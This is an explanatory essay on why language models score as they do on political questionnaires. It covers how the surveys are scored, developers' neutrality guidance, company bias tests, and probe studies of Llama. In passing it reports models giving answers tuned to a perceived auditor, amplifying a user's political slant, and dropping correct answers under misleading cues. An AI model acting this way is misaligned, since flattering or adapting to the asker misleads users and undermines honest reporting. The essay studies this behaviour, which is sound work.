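# How trained political neutrality shapes language models' answers to political surveys

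## What political surveys measure in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since early 2023, researchers have been giving chatbots political questionnaires, most of them written for people by pollsters or quiz designers, and scoring the answers much as they would score a person's. The scores are sometimes close to the middle but often left of centre, even though companies generally train their chatbots to be balanced on contested political issues.

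Researchers disagree about what these scores reflect. Some attribute them to a trained habit of presentation, others to the text the models learned from, the later training that turned them into assistants, or the tests themselves. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the tests contain and how answers become a score.

A model's *lean* is the average direction, left or right, of its answers on a given test. The term refers only to answers, not beliefs. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also defines a model's ideology by its behaviour, as a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions, and compares this to how political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from roll-call votes.

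Even people's survey answers are only indirect evidence of their opinions. Survey researchers call it *socially desirable responding* when people give the answer that seems most acceptable to others, regardless of what they would otherwise have said. Answers also shift with the perceived characteristics of the interviewer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) applies both ideas to language models. A model needs no motive to respond this way, since it may give the acceptable answer simply because its training rewarded such answers.

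### Base models and post-trained models

In the first of two broad stages of making a chatbot, developers train a network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, many of them web pages. The resulting *base model* supplies the most probable continuation of an input based on patterns in its training text, which *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes as the basic operation of any language model. If a researcher gives it a survey question, an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is another survey question or a paragraph about the polling firm.

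*Post-training* is the later work that turns a base model into an assistant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, describe the steps for Olmo 3, a model whose developers released its training data. In supervised fine-tuning the model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of example dialogues. Preference training comes next: it uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers of its own and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. (In Olmo 3 this last stage dealt mainly with mathematics and code.)

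The resulting assistant is the *post-trained model*, which papers often call the instruct or chat model. Almost all chatbots the public uses are post-trained models.

A base model may not answer a questionnaire at all. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that base models often failed to return a well-formed choice. They therefore measured the probability that the model assigned to each permitted option and recorded the most probable one. This method gives an answer to every item but does not record how strongly the model favours it. A model that assigns 95 per cent of the probability to "agree" is recorded the same way as one that assigns it 26 per cent and slightly less to each of three other options.

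### The main instruments

The political survey researchers have used most is the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the test's 62 propositions by topic: seven concern one's country and the world, 14 the economy, 18 personal social values, 12 wider society, five religion and six sex. A typical proposition is "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". The test offers no *neutral option*, such as "neither agree nor disagree", which makes it a *forced choice*, in which respondents must take a listed position and cannot qualify it. Röttger and colleagues therefore have to count neutral replies as invalid, though they regard neutrality as a perfectly reasonable response to a political proposition.

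A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The scoring formula is proprietary, so Sakhawat and colleagues submitted their models' answers to the official website. Törnberg and Schimmel instead wrote a simpler rule. They gave "strongly agree" 2 points, "agree" 1, "disagree" −1 and "strongly disagree" −2, and reversed the sign wherever agreement is the left-wing answer.

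Neither version is based on a representative sample of the public. As reference points, Röttger and colleagues plot the positions that the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, but the quiz designers chose where to put the centre of the compass. The axis labels should also be read with some care. Across the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, the social axis had almost no correlation with another questionnaire's authority scale (r = 0.03) but correlated strongly with its scale of cultural progressivism (r = 0.72).

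The Pew Political Typology groups people by their survey answers. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has published nine editions since 1987. The latest, presented in *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026), is based on a survey of 10,357 American adults. According to Pew Research Center's *About the Political Typology*, cluster analysis, a statistical procedure, sorts respondents into nine groups whose members answer 30 questions as similarly as possible. A public quiz then matches each visitor to the nearest group, though the match can be loose. According to Nadeem's *How we identified your typology group* (2021), the previous edition's quiz assigned everyone a group, including people who fitted none of them well.

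Pew Research Center's quiz *Where do you fit in the political typology?* mixes question formats. The question on same-sex marriage has a middle answer, "Neither good nor bad for society", while the one on the size of government has only two answers, a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. Pew has defended such pairs by saying that they show which statement people lean towards, even if neither is exactly right. The quiz sorts people into nine groups, but researchers who test models need not use them. Törnberg and Schimmel took 25 items from an earlier edition and report an average direction between −1 and +1. This average does not show which group a model resembles.

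Pew draws the typology's respondents from its American Trends Panel, a panel of randomly selected adults who answer surveys in successive waves. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) documents a wave with 9,750 respondents and a margin of sampling error of 1.4 percentage points. The panel's data are useful for studying language models because they show how each party's supporters answered every question. Törnberg and Schimmel use 1,540 questions from waves between 2017 and 2021 to measure how far a model's answers are from Democrats' answers and from Republicans' answers.

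The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers one would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps along the list of options, to turn one set of answers into the other. It is rescaled so that items with different numbers of options are comparable. Suppose that 70 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that always chooses it is 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so the item counts as closer to Democrats. The overall score is the share of items closer to Democrats, with 50 per cent as the midpoint. A middle option counts towards whichever party's supporters are nearer the middle on that question, so it isn't automatically scored as neutral. The human answers are several years older than the models.

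Aldahoul and colleagues compared language models with American voters using 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. They chose questions in areas such as abortion, gun control and policing, which 60,000 voters had answered. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and to reply in one word, usually "Support" or "Oppose". They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of answers on which respondents differ most, and scored each model on it. In the 2022 survey, self-described Strong Republicans average about +4.2 and Strong Democrats about −3. The score accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in answers, so two respondents with the same score may still disagree on many questions.

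For Europe, researchers often use voting-advice applications, websites where voters rate their agreement with policy statements and learn which party's answers are closest to theirs. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) collected 239 such statements from seven countries, with 20 to 60 in each questionnaire. The applications compare users' answers with those of real parties, so their designers don't have to decide which answer is left-wing. However, Bruinsma found in a thesis on these applications that phrasing a statement positively or negatively changed both human users' answers and the party they matched.

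Ceron and colleagues reuse the 239 statements but don't compare the model to any party. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combine these with 12 sets of instructions and sample every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Their score for a policy area runs from −1 to +1. A score near either end means the model consistently takes the same side, and a score near zero means it switches between sides.

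### How a score comes out near zero

A score of zero therefore represents the designers' idea of the centre on one test and wavering on another. Very different sets of answers can produce a zero even on the same test with the same scoring rule.

A survey might have ten political statements. Agreeing is the right-wing answer to five of them and the left-wing answer to the other five. Each left-wing answer counts as −1, each right-wing answer as +1 and anything else as 0, and the score is the average.

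| How the model answers | Its ten codes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the neutral option every time | ten 0s | 0 |
| Refuses every time, and the researcher enters 0 | ten 0s | 0 |
| Takes the right-wing side on five issues and the left-wing side on five | five +1, five −1 | 0 |
| Picks "agree" or "disagree" at random | about five of each | near 0 |
| Agrees with everything | five +1, five −1 | 0 |

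A model's score depends heavily on how the researcher handles the refusals in the second row. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to four statements and declines the other six. If the researcher counts the refusals as zeros, the model scores −0.4. If the researcher drops them, it scores −1.0, the furthest left possible, based on only four answers. Törnberg and Schimmel exclude replies in which they could not identify a choice. These made up 6.8 per cent of replies in the first phase of their experiment, too few to move the overall average much.

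The third row shows *offsetting answers*, strong positions that cancel in the average, a pattern political scientists also see in voters. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a person may score as moderate by holding moderate opinions throughout, no opinions, or strong opinions on opposite sides, and scholars still dispute which is most common. The largest group in the Pew typology, which Kiley and colleagues call the Order and Opportunity Left, illustrates this mixture. Its members are economically liberal and mostly lean Democratic, yet 74 per cent of them think it extremely or very important for the country to maintain secure borders, compared with 43 per cent of another group, the Loyal Liberals.

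Random answers also look moderate. If a model in effect tosses a coin for each of the ten statements, it scores exactly zero about one time in four and between −0.2 and +0.2 about two times in three. Random scores tend to be even closer to zero on longer tests. Their typical distance from zero is one divided by the square root of the number of items, which is 0.32 for ten items and 0.13 for 62.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found a preference across 43 models for whichever option was labelled "A". When they corrected for the order and labels of the options, the models' survey answers became closer to uniformly random.

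Constant agreement, the last row, can be just as empty of political content. In an extreme case, Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral Nemo answered every item with whichever option was listed first, "Support" or "Oppose". When "Support" came first, the model seemed to agree with everything. Combining the results from both orders would have made it look perfectly balanced. They excluded the model from their comparison.

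Researchers can distinguish some of these cases if they keep the individual answers. The variance of the codes is 0 for the model that always chooses the neutral option and 1 for the one with offsetting answers. Variance does not distinguish offsetting answers from random ones, but repeating the survey does, because a second run reproduces firm positions but mostly not random answers. Detecting constant agreement requires reversed statements like those of Ceron and colleagues, because a model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has taken no side on the issue.

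### When agreement alone produces a lean

In the ten-item example constant agreement cancels out only because the test is balanced. The Political Compass Test is not. Törnberg and Schimmel went through its 62 propositions by hand and found 36 with which agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 with which it is the left-wing one. They left six uncoded as non-political or ambiguous, among them "Astrology accurately explains many things." Under their rule a model that answers "agree" throughout collects +1 on the first set, −1 on the second and nothing on the six:

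(36 − 20) / 62 = 16 / 62 ≈ +0.26

A model that answers "agree" to every item scores +0.26, a small but visible lean to the right on a scale from −2 to +2, even though it has not distinguished one proposition from another. Answering "strongly agree" throughout would double the score to +0.52, and answering "disagree" throughout would make it −0.26. Nearly all of the imbalance comes from the social items, of which 25 are right-coded and 10 left-coded. Of the economic items, 11 are right-coded and 10 left-coded. A model that agrees with everything would thus average +0.43 on the coded social items and only +0.05 on the coded economic ones.

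The exact figure depends on Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, which involves judgement (they class "Schools should not make classroom attendance compulsory" as left-wing), and the official site's weights may give a different figure. The direction of the effect is more useful than its exact size. A tendency to agree pushes scores on this test to the right, so it cannot explain why the models they examined leaned left on it, as those models also did on the typology and panel items. A tendency to disagree would push scores to the left and could account for some of a left-wing score.

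A published score, then, is compatible with several quite different sets of answers. Which of them produces the scores that language models actually get?

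## What developers tell models to do with political questions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both ask their models in written guidelines to present several sides of contested political questions and not to volunteer a view. Guidance of this kind is the *neutrality norm*. If every model followed it and every test recorded its answers accurately, most scores would be near the middle.

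OpenAI's guidance is in the Model Spec, a long public document about how the company's models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 covers political questions in a chapter called "Seek the truth together" (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six behaviours the company wants from Claude and some of the character traits it trains its models on. Google has released a specification too. xAI and Meta have released the system prompts for Grok 4 and Llama 4, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described how they test for political balance, so readers can compare their aims with their results.

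### Four separate instructions

People use "neutrality" for at least four instructions, and a model can follow one of them while breaking another.

The most familiar instruction is to present several sides. Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants its model to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". Where people disagree, the model should give the strongest arguments for each position, and the attention each view gets should reflect its "level of acceptance and evidential support". An answer that fully follows OpenAI's guidance could therefore spend more words on one side, and a researcher who scored answers by their emphasis might record a small lean.

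Withholding an opinion is different from presenting both sides fairly, since a model could describe the abortion debate fairly and then say which side it prefers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and one acceptable reply is that the model has no opinions on the subject but can present varying perspectives. Anthropic has trained Claude on a trait that covers topics such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration, and includes the sentence "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". This trait leaves open whether Claude has an opinion, whereas OpenAI's sample reply denies that the model has one. Both would produce a missing answer on a questionnaire, so survey results cannot show which description fits a model better.

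Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants balance on every question. For factual questions, OpenAI asks for the position with the strongest scientific support, and it wants the model to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It calls hedging where no valid opposing view exists "false neutrality". In one of its examples, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person if that could stop a nuclear war, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. OpenAI wants the model to reply "Yes", and it classes a paragraph about the many factors to consider as a violation. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to be accurate on any topic.

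The hard part is deciding which questions are contested. Both companies give criteria and examples rather than a complete list, and voters disagree about what is settled. The statement that human activity is warming the climate has strong scientific support but divides Americans along party lines. A model that followed OpenAI's guidance would agree with the statement, and many surveys would score that as the left-wing answer.

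The last instruction concerns the user's framing, where the companies distinguish explicit requests from slanted questions. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, or that Stalin was a good leader, OpenAI wants the model to write one. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to put most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. A business that builds a product on an OpenAI model may instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI does not treat a slanted question as such an instruction. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override, so that it does not change with the mood of a conversation. Similarly, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT's personalisation settings change how the chatbot communicates facts but not the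 facts themselves.

A model departs from the guidance if it answers the same survey item differently because the wording suggests that a liberal or a conservative is asking. It can answer as a conservative and still follow the guidance if the researcher told it to.

In the United States, companies now also have a commercial reason to adopt such guidance. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" requires companies doing business with the government to supply chatbots free from political bias. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget had until 20 November to tell agencies how to buy models that meet the order's standards of "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Axios also noted that the order's definition of bias relies on the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity programmes.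 Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's post of 13 November in the context of this campaign. The order may well affect how companies word and advertise their guidance, but it did not create the norm, because Anthropic had been training models on political character traits since early 2024.

### From written guidance to behaviour

For a published rule to affect a model, the developer has to use it in training, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), or include its text in the model's input each time someone uses the model. There are several ways to do this, and they draw on the stages of post-training described earlier.

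The simplest method is to include balanced replies to questions about taxes or immigration among the example dialogues used in training. After training on enough of these, the model assigns high probability to a reply that begins with what supporters argue and low probability to one that begins "Yes, because". With preference comparisons, the developer doesn't need to write an ideal reply and only has to favour a balanced reply over one that takes a side.

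Model-graded rewards use the written guidance more directly, because a second model scores each reply against the rule during reinforcement learning. How well this works depends on the grader. If the grader treats a loaded phrase as ordinary language, for example, training won't discourage the model from using that phrase.

Anthropic calls its method character training. The company writes traits in the first person and uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that better match them. *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that Claude ranks its own replies by how well they fit the traits, and that Anthropic trains a preference model on those rankings without human feedback. One trait, which is almost a target for a survey score, is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In principle, a model could satisfy this over a long questionnaire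 by balancing left-wing answers with right-wing ones. But rewarding each reply separately would discourage that, since a firm answer on gun control may be enough to identify a side.

Unlike training, a system prompt changes no parameters, and its effect disappears when someone removes it. Anthropic has put the six behaviours into the system prompt of Claude.ai, its public website and app. The company reports that this can make a substantial difference, though Claude still sometimes departs from the behaviours. People who use Claude through the programming interface can write their own instructions and need not follow Anthropic's standards of political balance. Researchers often run questionnaires this way. Unless they add the Claude.ai prompt, they measure the effects of training rather than the answers a visitor to the website would see.

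Anthropic has confirmed two of these steps for politics, character training and system prompts. OpenAI has confirmed less. It writes that it trains models towards the Model Spec and evaluates them against it, and it mentions deliberative alignment, a technique in which a model learns the text of the developer's rules and reasons about them before answering. But it calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves training recipes out of it. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's political bias evaluation as a way to "test and train" its models. This suggests that OpenAI uses graded political answers somewhere in training, but does not show how. Neither company confirms using example answers specifically to teach political balance, though it is plausible that they do. Only Anthropic confirms using preference comparisons, which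 it makes by having Claude rank its own replies.

OpenAI also gives reasons why its models don't yet match the Spec. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects within about three months, so training may lag behind it. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model may produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in unfamiliar conditions.

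The last of these reasons is the most relevant to political tests. Training on conversations about tax policy might teach a model to weigh arguments on contested issues, or it might teach only the habit of writing a paragraph for each side. The two would be hard to tell apart in ordinary chat. But a questionnaire that allows only one-word answers leaves no room for those paragraphs, and a model that had learned only the habit could not use it to choose an answer.

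*SpecEval* (2025) gives a rough idea of how closely models follow their developers' specifications. It used 2,360 prompts based on the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and language models judged the replies of 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average. It scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Both instructions are part of what people call neutrality, so a single neutrality score would have hidden this difference.

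### How developers test for balance

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. It has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, and the five run from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On immigration, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative prompt complains of an invasion and asks why "we" don't use the military to make the borders safer. A grader, the model GPT-5 thinking, then scores each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 would be perfectly objective. It looks for five faults:

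- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The worst bias scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Small scores are hard to interpret because even the reference replies that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Their most common faults were expressing personal opinions, giving uneven coverage and amplifying the user's slant.

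The score measures how far a reply departs from the guidance, not whether it departs to the left or the right. One result hints at a direction, because charged liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of replies more than charged conservative prompts did across OpenAI's models. Since the models often amplified a user's slant and rarely dismissed their view, they may have gone along with angry liberals more readily than with angry conservatives. This reading is likely but not certain, because uneven coverage could also have contributed.

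OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If, say, one reply in a thousand concerned politics, the figure would be compatible with bias in nearly a tenth of those replies. The estimate indicates how often the average user meets political bias, but gives very little information about how a model answers political questions.

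Anthropic's test compares a model's responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts, which cover 150 topics and nine types of task. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives. For example, one might ask for a case for the Democratic approach to healthcare and the other for a case for the Republican approach. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

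On this measure of even-handedness, the top four models were Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 per cent), Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94). GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. It also warns that it could not keep every condition equal. One inequality in the setup favoured its own models, because Claude ran with the system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any system prompt.

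Using a Claude model to grade Claude could bias the results, so Anthropic had other models grade a subsample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92 per cent of the pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise reached only 85 per cent agreement. High agreement between two models shows that they apply the rubric similarly, but it does not rule out a shared bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a subsample of 250 prompts, reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one of the replies sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such pairs as even-handed.

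Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent, the highest figures in the comparison. Both models treated the two sides alike far more often, in about 95 per cent of prompt pairs. The two measures can differ this much because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay or an argument, and a model can be fair across two such requests by writing two equally one-sided essays.

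Unlike political surveys, both tests use open-ended prompts and don't place a model on a left–right scale. OpenAI explains that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass Test cover only a small part of everyday use and miss how bias appears in real conversations. This is a sound reason to design a product test differently, but the difference means that a good result on either company's test doesn't contradict a left-of-centre score on a questionnaire. A model could write equally strong essays for and against gun control and still pick the left-wing option whenever a survey made it choose. Anthropic's test comes closest to a survey with prompts that ask whether the model would support some policy, but even there the model can reply at any length.

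### What the guidance predicts for a survey item

The predicted effect of the guidance depends on the answer format. If a model follows the guidance, its *open answer* (a reply in its own words) to the Political Compass Test proposition "The freer the market, the freer the people" will give arguments for and against but no verdict. This prediction is the best supported, because the companies test open answers and mostly use them in their examples. A researcher would have to record such a reply as neutral or as no answer.

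A model that follows the guidance should usually choose a neutral option on contested items when the questionnaire includes one, but this depends heavily on the option's wording. "Prefer not to say" lets the model withhold its opinion, and "Neither agree nor disagree" comes close to that. But the middle answer to the Pew quiz's question on same-sex marriage, "Neither good nor bad for society", is a claim about the effects of same-sex marriage, so a model that chooses it has taken a position. If the neutrality norm explains a model's answers, the model should choose an option to decline more often than a middle opinion like this one. A model that chose both equally often might just favour whichever option is in the middle of the list.

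The guidance helps least with forced-choice questions. OpenAI wants the model not to take a stance, but it also treats refusing to discuss a sensitive topic as an agenda of its own. Because explicit user instructions can override the default of objectivity, an instruction to pick an option probably permits the model to do so, but the Model Spec does not specify which option it should pick. Its closest example is a user who insists that the model must take a side in a debate, or else the user will be punished. In the acceptable reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on "YES". OpenAI adds that a model under such pressure should remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's point of view, but the model cannot include this reminder when a questionnaire accepts only a single letter.

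None of Anthropic's six behaviours or the traits quoted in its post covers forced choice. The behaviours discourage "unsolicited political opinions", which doesn't rule out answering a questionnaire that asks for one. The trait about not taking sides on controversial topics is stricter and seems to favour declining. For the same proposition, OpenAI's guidance suggests an arbitrary choice, while Anthropic's suggests a refusal, which a researcher would record as a zero or leave out.

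When no rule settles a contested item, small tendencies from the training data or post-training could tip the probabilities a language model assigns to the options, as could the order in which the options appear. Its answers could therefore differ from fair coin flips, which would change from one run to the next and average near zero. A model that copied OpenAI's example too literally would agree with everything, which alone would place it slightly to the right on the Political Compass Test under Törnberg and Schimmel's coding.

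Items that the model treats as settled complicate all of these predictions. Suppose that two of the ten statements in the earlier example are of this kind, and the survey codes the plain answer to both as left-wing. The other eight are contested, and the model follows the guidance on all ten.

| Format and coding | Eight contested statements | Two settled statements | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
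| Open answer, balanced replies entered as 0 | eight 0s | two −1 | −0.2 |
| Open answer, balanced replies left out | no codes | two −1 | −1.0 |
| Neutral option available | eight 0s | two −1 | −0.2 |
| Forced choice, a fair coin for each contested item | about four +1, four −1 | two −1 | −0.2 over many runs |

A model can thus score left of centre while doing what its developer asked. It would score right of centre if the plain answers to the settled items were right-coded, so the result depends on which statements the survey includes. Scores from single runs under forced choice would also vary a good deal, typically by about 0.28 in either direction with only eight coin flips.

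The size of a lean is therefore more informative than its existence. As long as non-answers count as zeros, settled items can move the average by at most their share of the questionnaire, which is 0.2 in this example. A model that scored −0.6 on every run would have to be giving left-wing answers to contested statements too, which neither company tells it to do in its guidance.

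## The view that neutrality is a trained rule of presentation

A chatbot that answers a question about abortion with a paragraph for each side may simply have learned to present its answers that way. On this view, a base model learns from its training text how conservatives and progressives argue. Post-training then teaches it to describe both positions, without removing what it learned about either.

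Developers' guidance makes this view plausible. Anthropic asks Claude to put a viewpoint in its supporters' own terms, which it could hardly do if training had erased its knowledge of how those supporters write. A more general argument is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises it as the claim that a model learns what it knows before post-training, which mainly teaches it a format and a style.

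Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that Meta released in versions from before and after post-training. The two versions stored facts in almost the same places (maps of the places correlated at 0.98 or more), and similar internal patterns separated true statements from false ones. Post-training added some new representations of facts, but it most clearly changed the pattern linked to refusing harmful requests.

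In *The Neutral Mask*, the political scientist Wendy Tam (2026) uses the same pair of models to make the fullest case for this view as it applies to partisan politics. She distinguishes functional neutrality, where a model's text favours neither party, from structural neutrality, where its internal structure doesn't distinguish the parties either. She argues that post-training gave Llama only functional neutrality, by "severing the causal pathway" from its partisan knowledge to its text.

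A model can lack structural neutrality without preferring a party. It has to tell Republican arguments from Democratic ones to summarise both fairly. Tam's method detects knowledge of how both parties write, whereas the word "mask" suggests a hidden preference for one of them.

### Finding a partisan direction

As Llama reads a text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every fragment. These lists are the model's internal states, and anyone can record them because Meta publishes the model's parameters. A probe is a simple classifier trained on such recordings. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

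score = h · w

Here h is the internal state and w is the list of weights. One can picture h as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and w as an arrow. The score measures how far the point lies along the arrow, which is why researchers call w a direction.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) had already found a *partisan direction* in the post-trained model. She recorded the model's internal states on 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party. The probe did little better than chance in the earliest layers, but at layer 18 it reached an AUC of 0.935, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5 per cent of the time. The average score was 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic tweets. Tam used layer 18 for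 her later experiments because the direction was stable there and enough layers followed for a change to affect the model's text.

When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Given the spread of scores she reports, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would get roughly 84 per cent right. The model's internal states therefore contain more information about party than its answers do, as the view requires. But a probe responds to anything that distinguishes the parties' tweets, including topic, tone and layout. Laubrock also cautions that a probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use.

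### The same prompts before and after post-training

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam prepared 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...". She gave them to both versions of Llama and computed each one's partisan score at layer 18, with positive scores on the Republican side.

| Score on 84 prompts | Base model | Post-trained model |
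| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average, fell by about 70 per cent. The base model completed its highest-scoring prompt, "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", in the conservative think tank's own voice, and its lowest-scoring prompt, "The ACLU fights for...", as a member of the civil liberties group. The assistant described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. The base model called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment, so it didn't consistently take one party's side. Both models gave similar advice about the steak, and their scores were almost the same.

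The base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20 without the Heritage Foundation prompt, so that one extreme score doesn't explain the narrowing. It is harder to say what narrowed, because Tam fitted the probe only to the post-trained model and warns against interpreting the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. For example, the Heritage Foundation's score is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, too far for a probe trained on tweets to be reliable.

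The comparison therefore can't show that post-training left the base model's partisan structure intact. Testing that would require training a second probe on the base model and checking whether the two directions match. Studies of other properties in the same pair of models have had mixed results. Du and colleagues found a close match for truth. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did so on 11 prompts and the assistant on about 5,950. In Llama and three other model families, the internal signal for this behaviour was three to five times weaker in the base model, and its direction barely matched the assistant's. Knowledge of how the parties write seems more like factual knowledge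 than like a habit of giving in to cues, so Tam's assumption is reasonable but untested.

The format of the prompts might also explain some of the narrowing. Chatbots normally receive a message between special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) notes that chat-specific behaviour often concentrates at these markers. Tam doesn't say whether she used them, or at which point in the prompt she measured the score. Her examples suggest that she used them for the assistant. It responds to "Medicare for All would..." by starting a new sentence, whereas in *The Amplifying Mirror* the same model continues the old one. If she measured the assistant's scores at a marker common to all prompts and the base model's at the last word of each prompt, the assistant's scores would be more alike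 regardless of how post-training had affected its politics.

### Why Tam attributes the Republican-side score to style

The average score moved further from zero after post-training, from 0.101 to 0.169. Tam argues that the score reflects how the assistant writes rather than a political preference. Taken at face value, the score would place the assistant further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, but its text is balanced, and most studies that find a political lean in chatbots find a left-wing one.

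Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each internal state by adding up a few of them in varying amounts. Her dictionary has 32,768 features, and at most 64 can be active for any one state. Because of this limit, a feature often comes to represent something a person can name. She worked out what features represent by reading the 30 tweets that activated each one most strongly.

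Five of the features that best distinguish the parties had recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. None of the five was active in the assistant on any of the 84 prompts.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the base model, Tam describes only seven activations of these features out of a possible 420. Six came from one feature, and three of those six were on prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The features can also be active in the assistant when it processes openly partisan text, because the autoencoder learned them from the post-trained model's states on congressional tweets. Their inactivity on short prompts is consistent with partisan knowledge surviving post-training, but it hardly shows that post-training switched anything off.

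The autoencoder also allows Tam to divide the average score of 0.169 into three parts.

| Part of the assistant's average score | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Constant in the autoencoder | 0.114 |
| Active features | 0.041 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 |

The constant is the same for every input, and the features largely cancel out. On a typical prompt, about 34 features raise the score by a total of 0.232 and about 30 lower it by 0.191. One feature accounts for about 0.03 of the difference. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that activate it most strongly. These tweets cover subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl, but they share a formal style, with numbered items and cited sources. An assistant that has learned to answer in orderly lists therefore lays out its answers like these mostly Republican tweets, and the probe detects the similarity.

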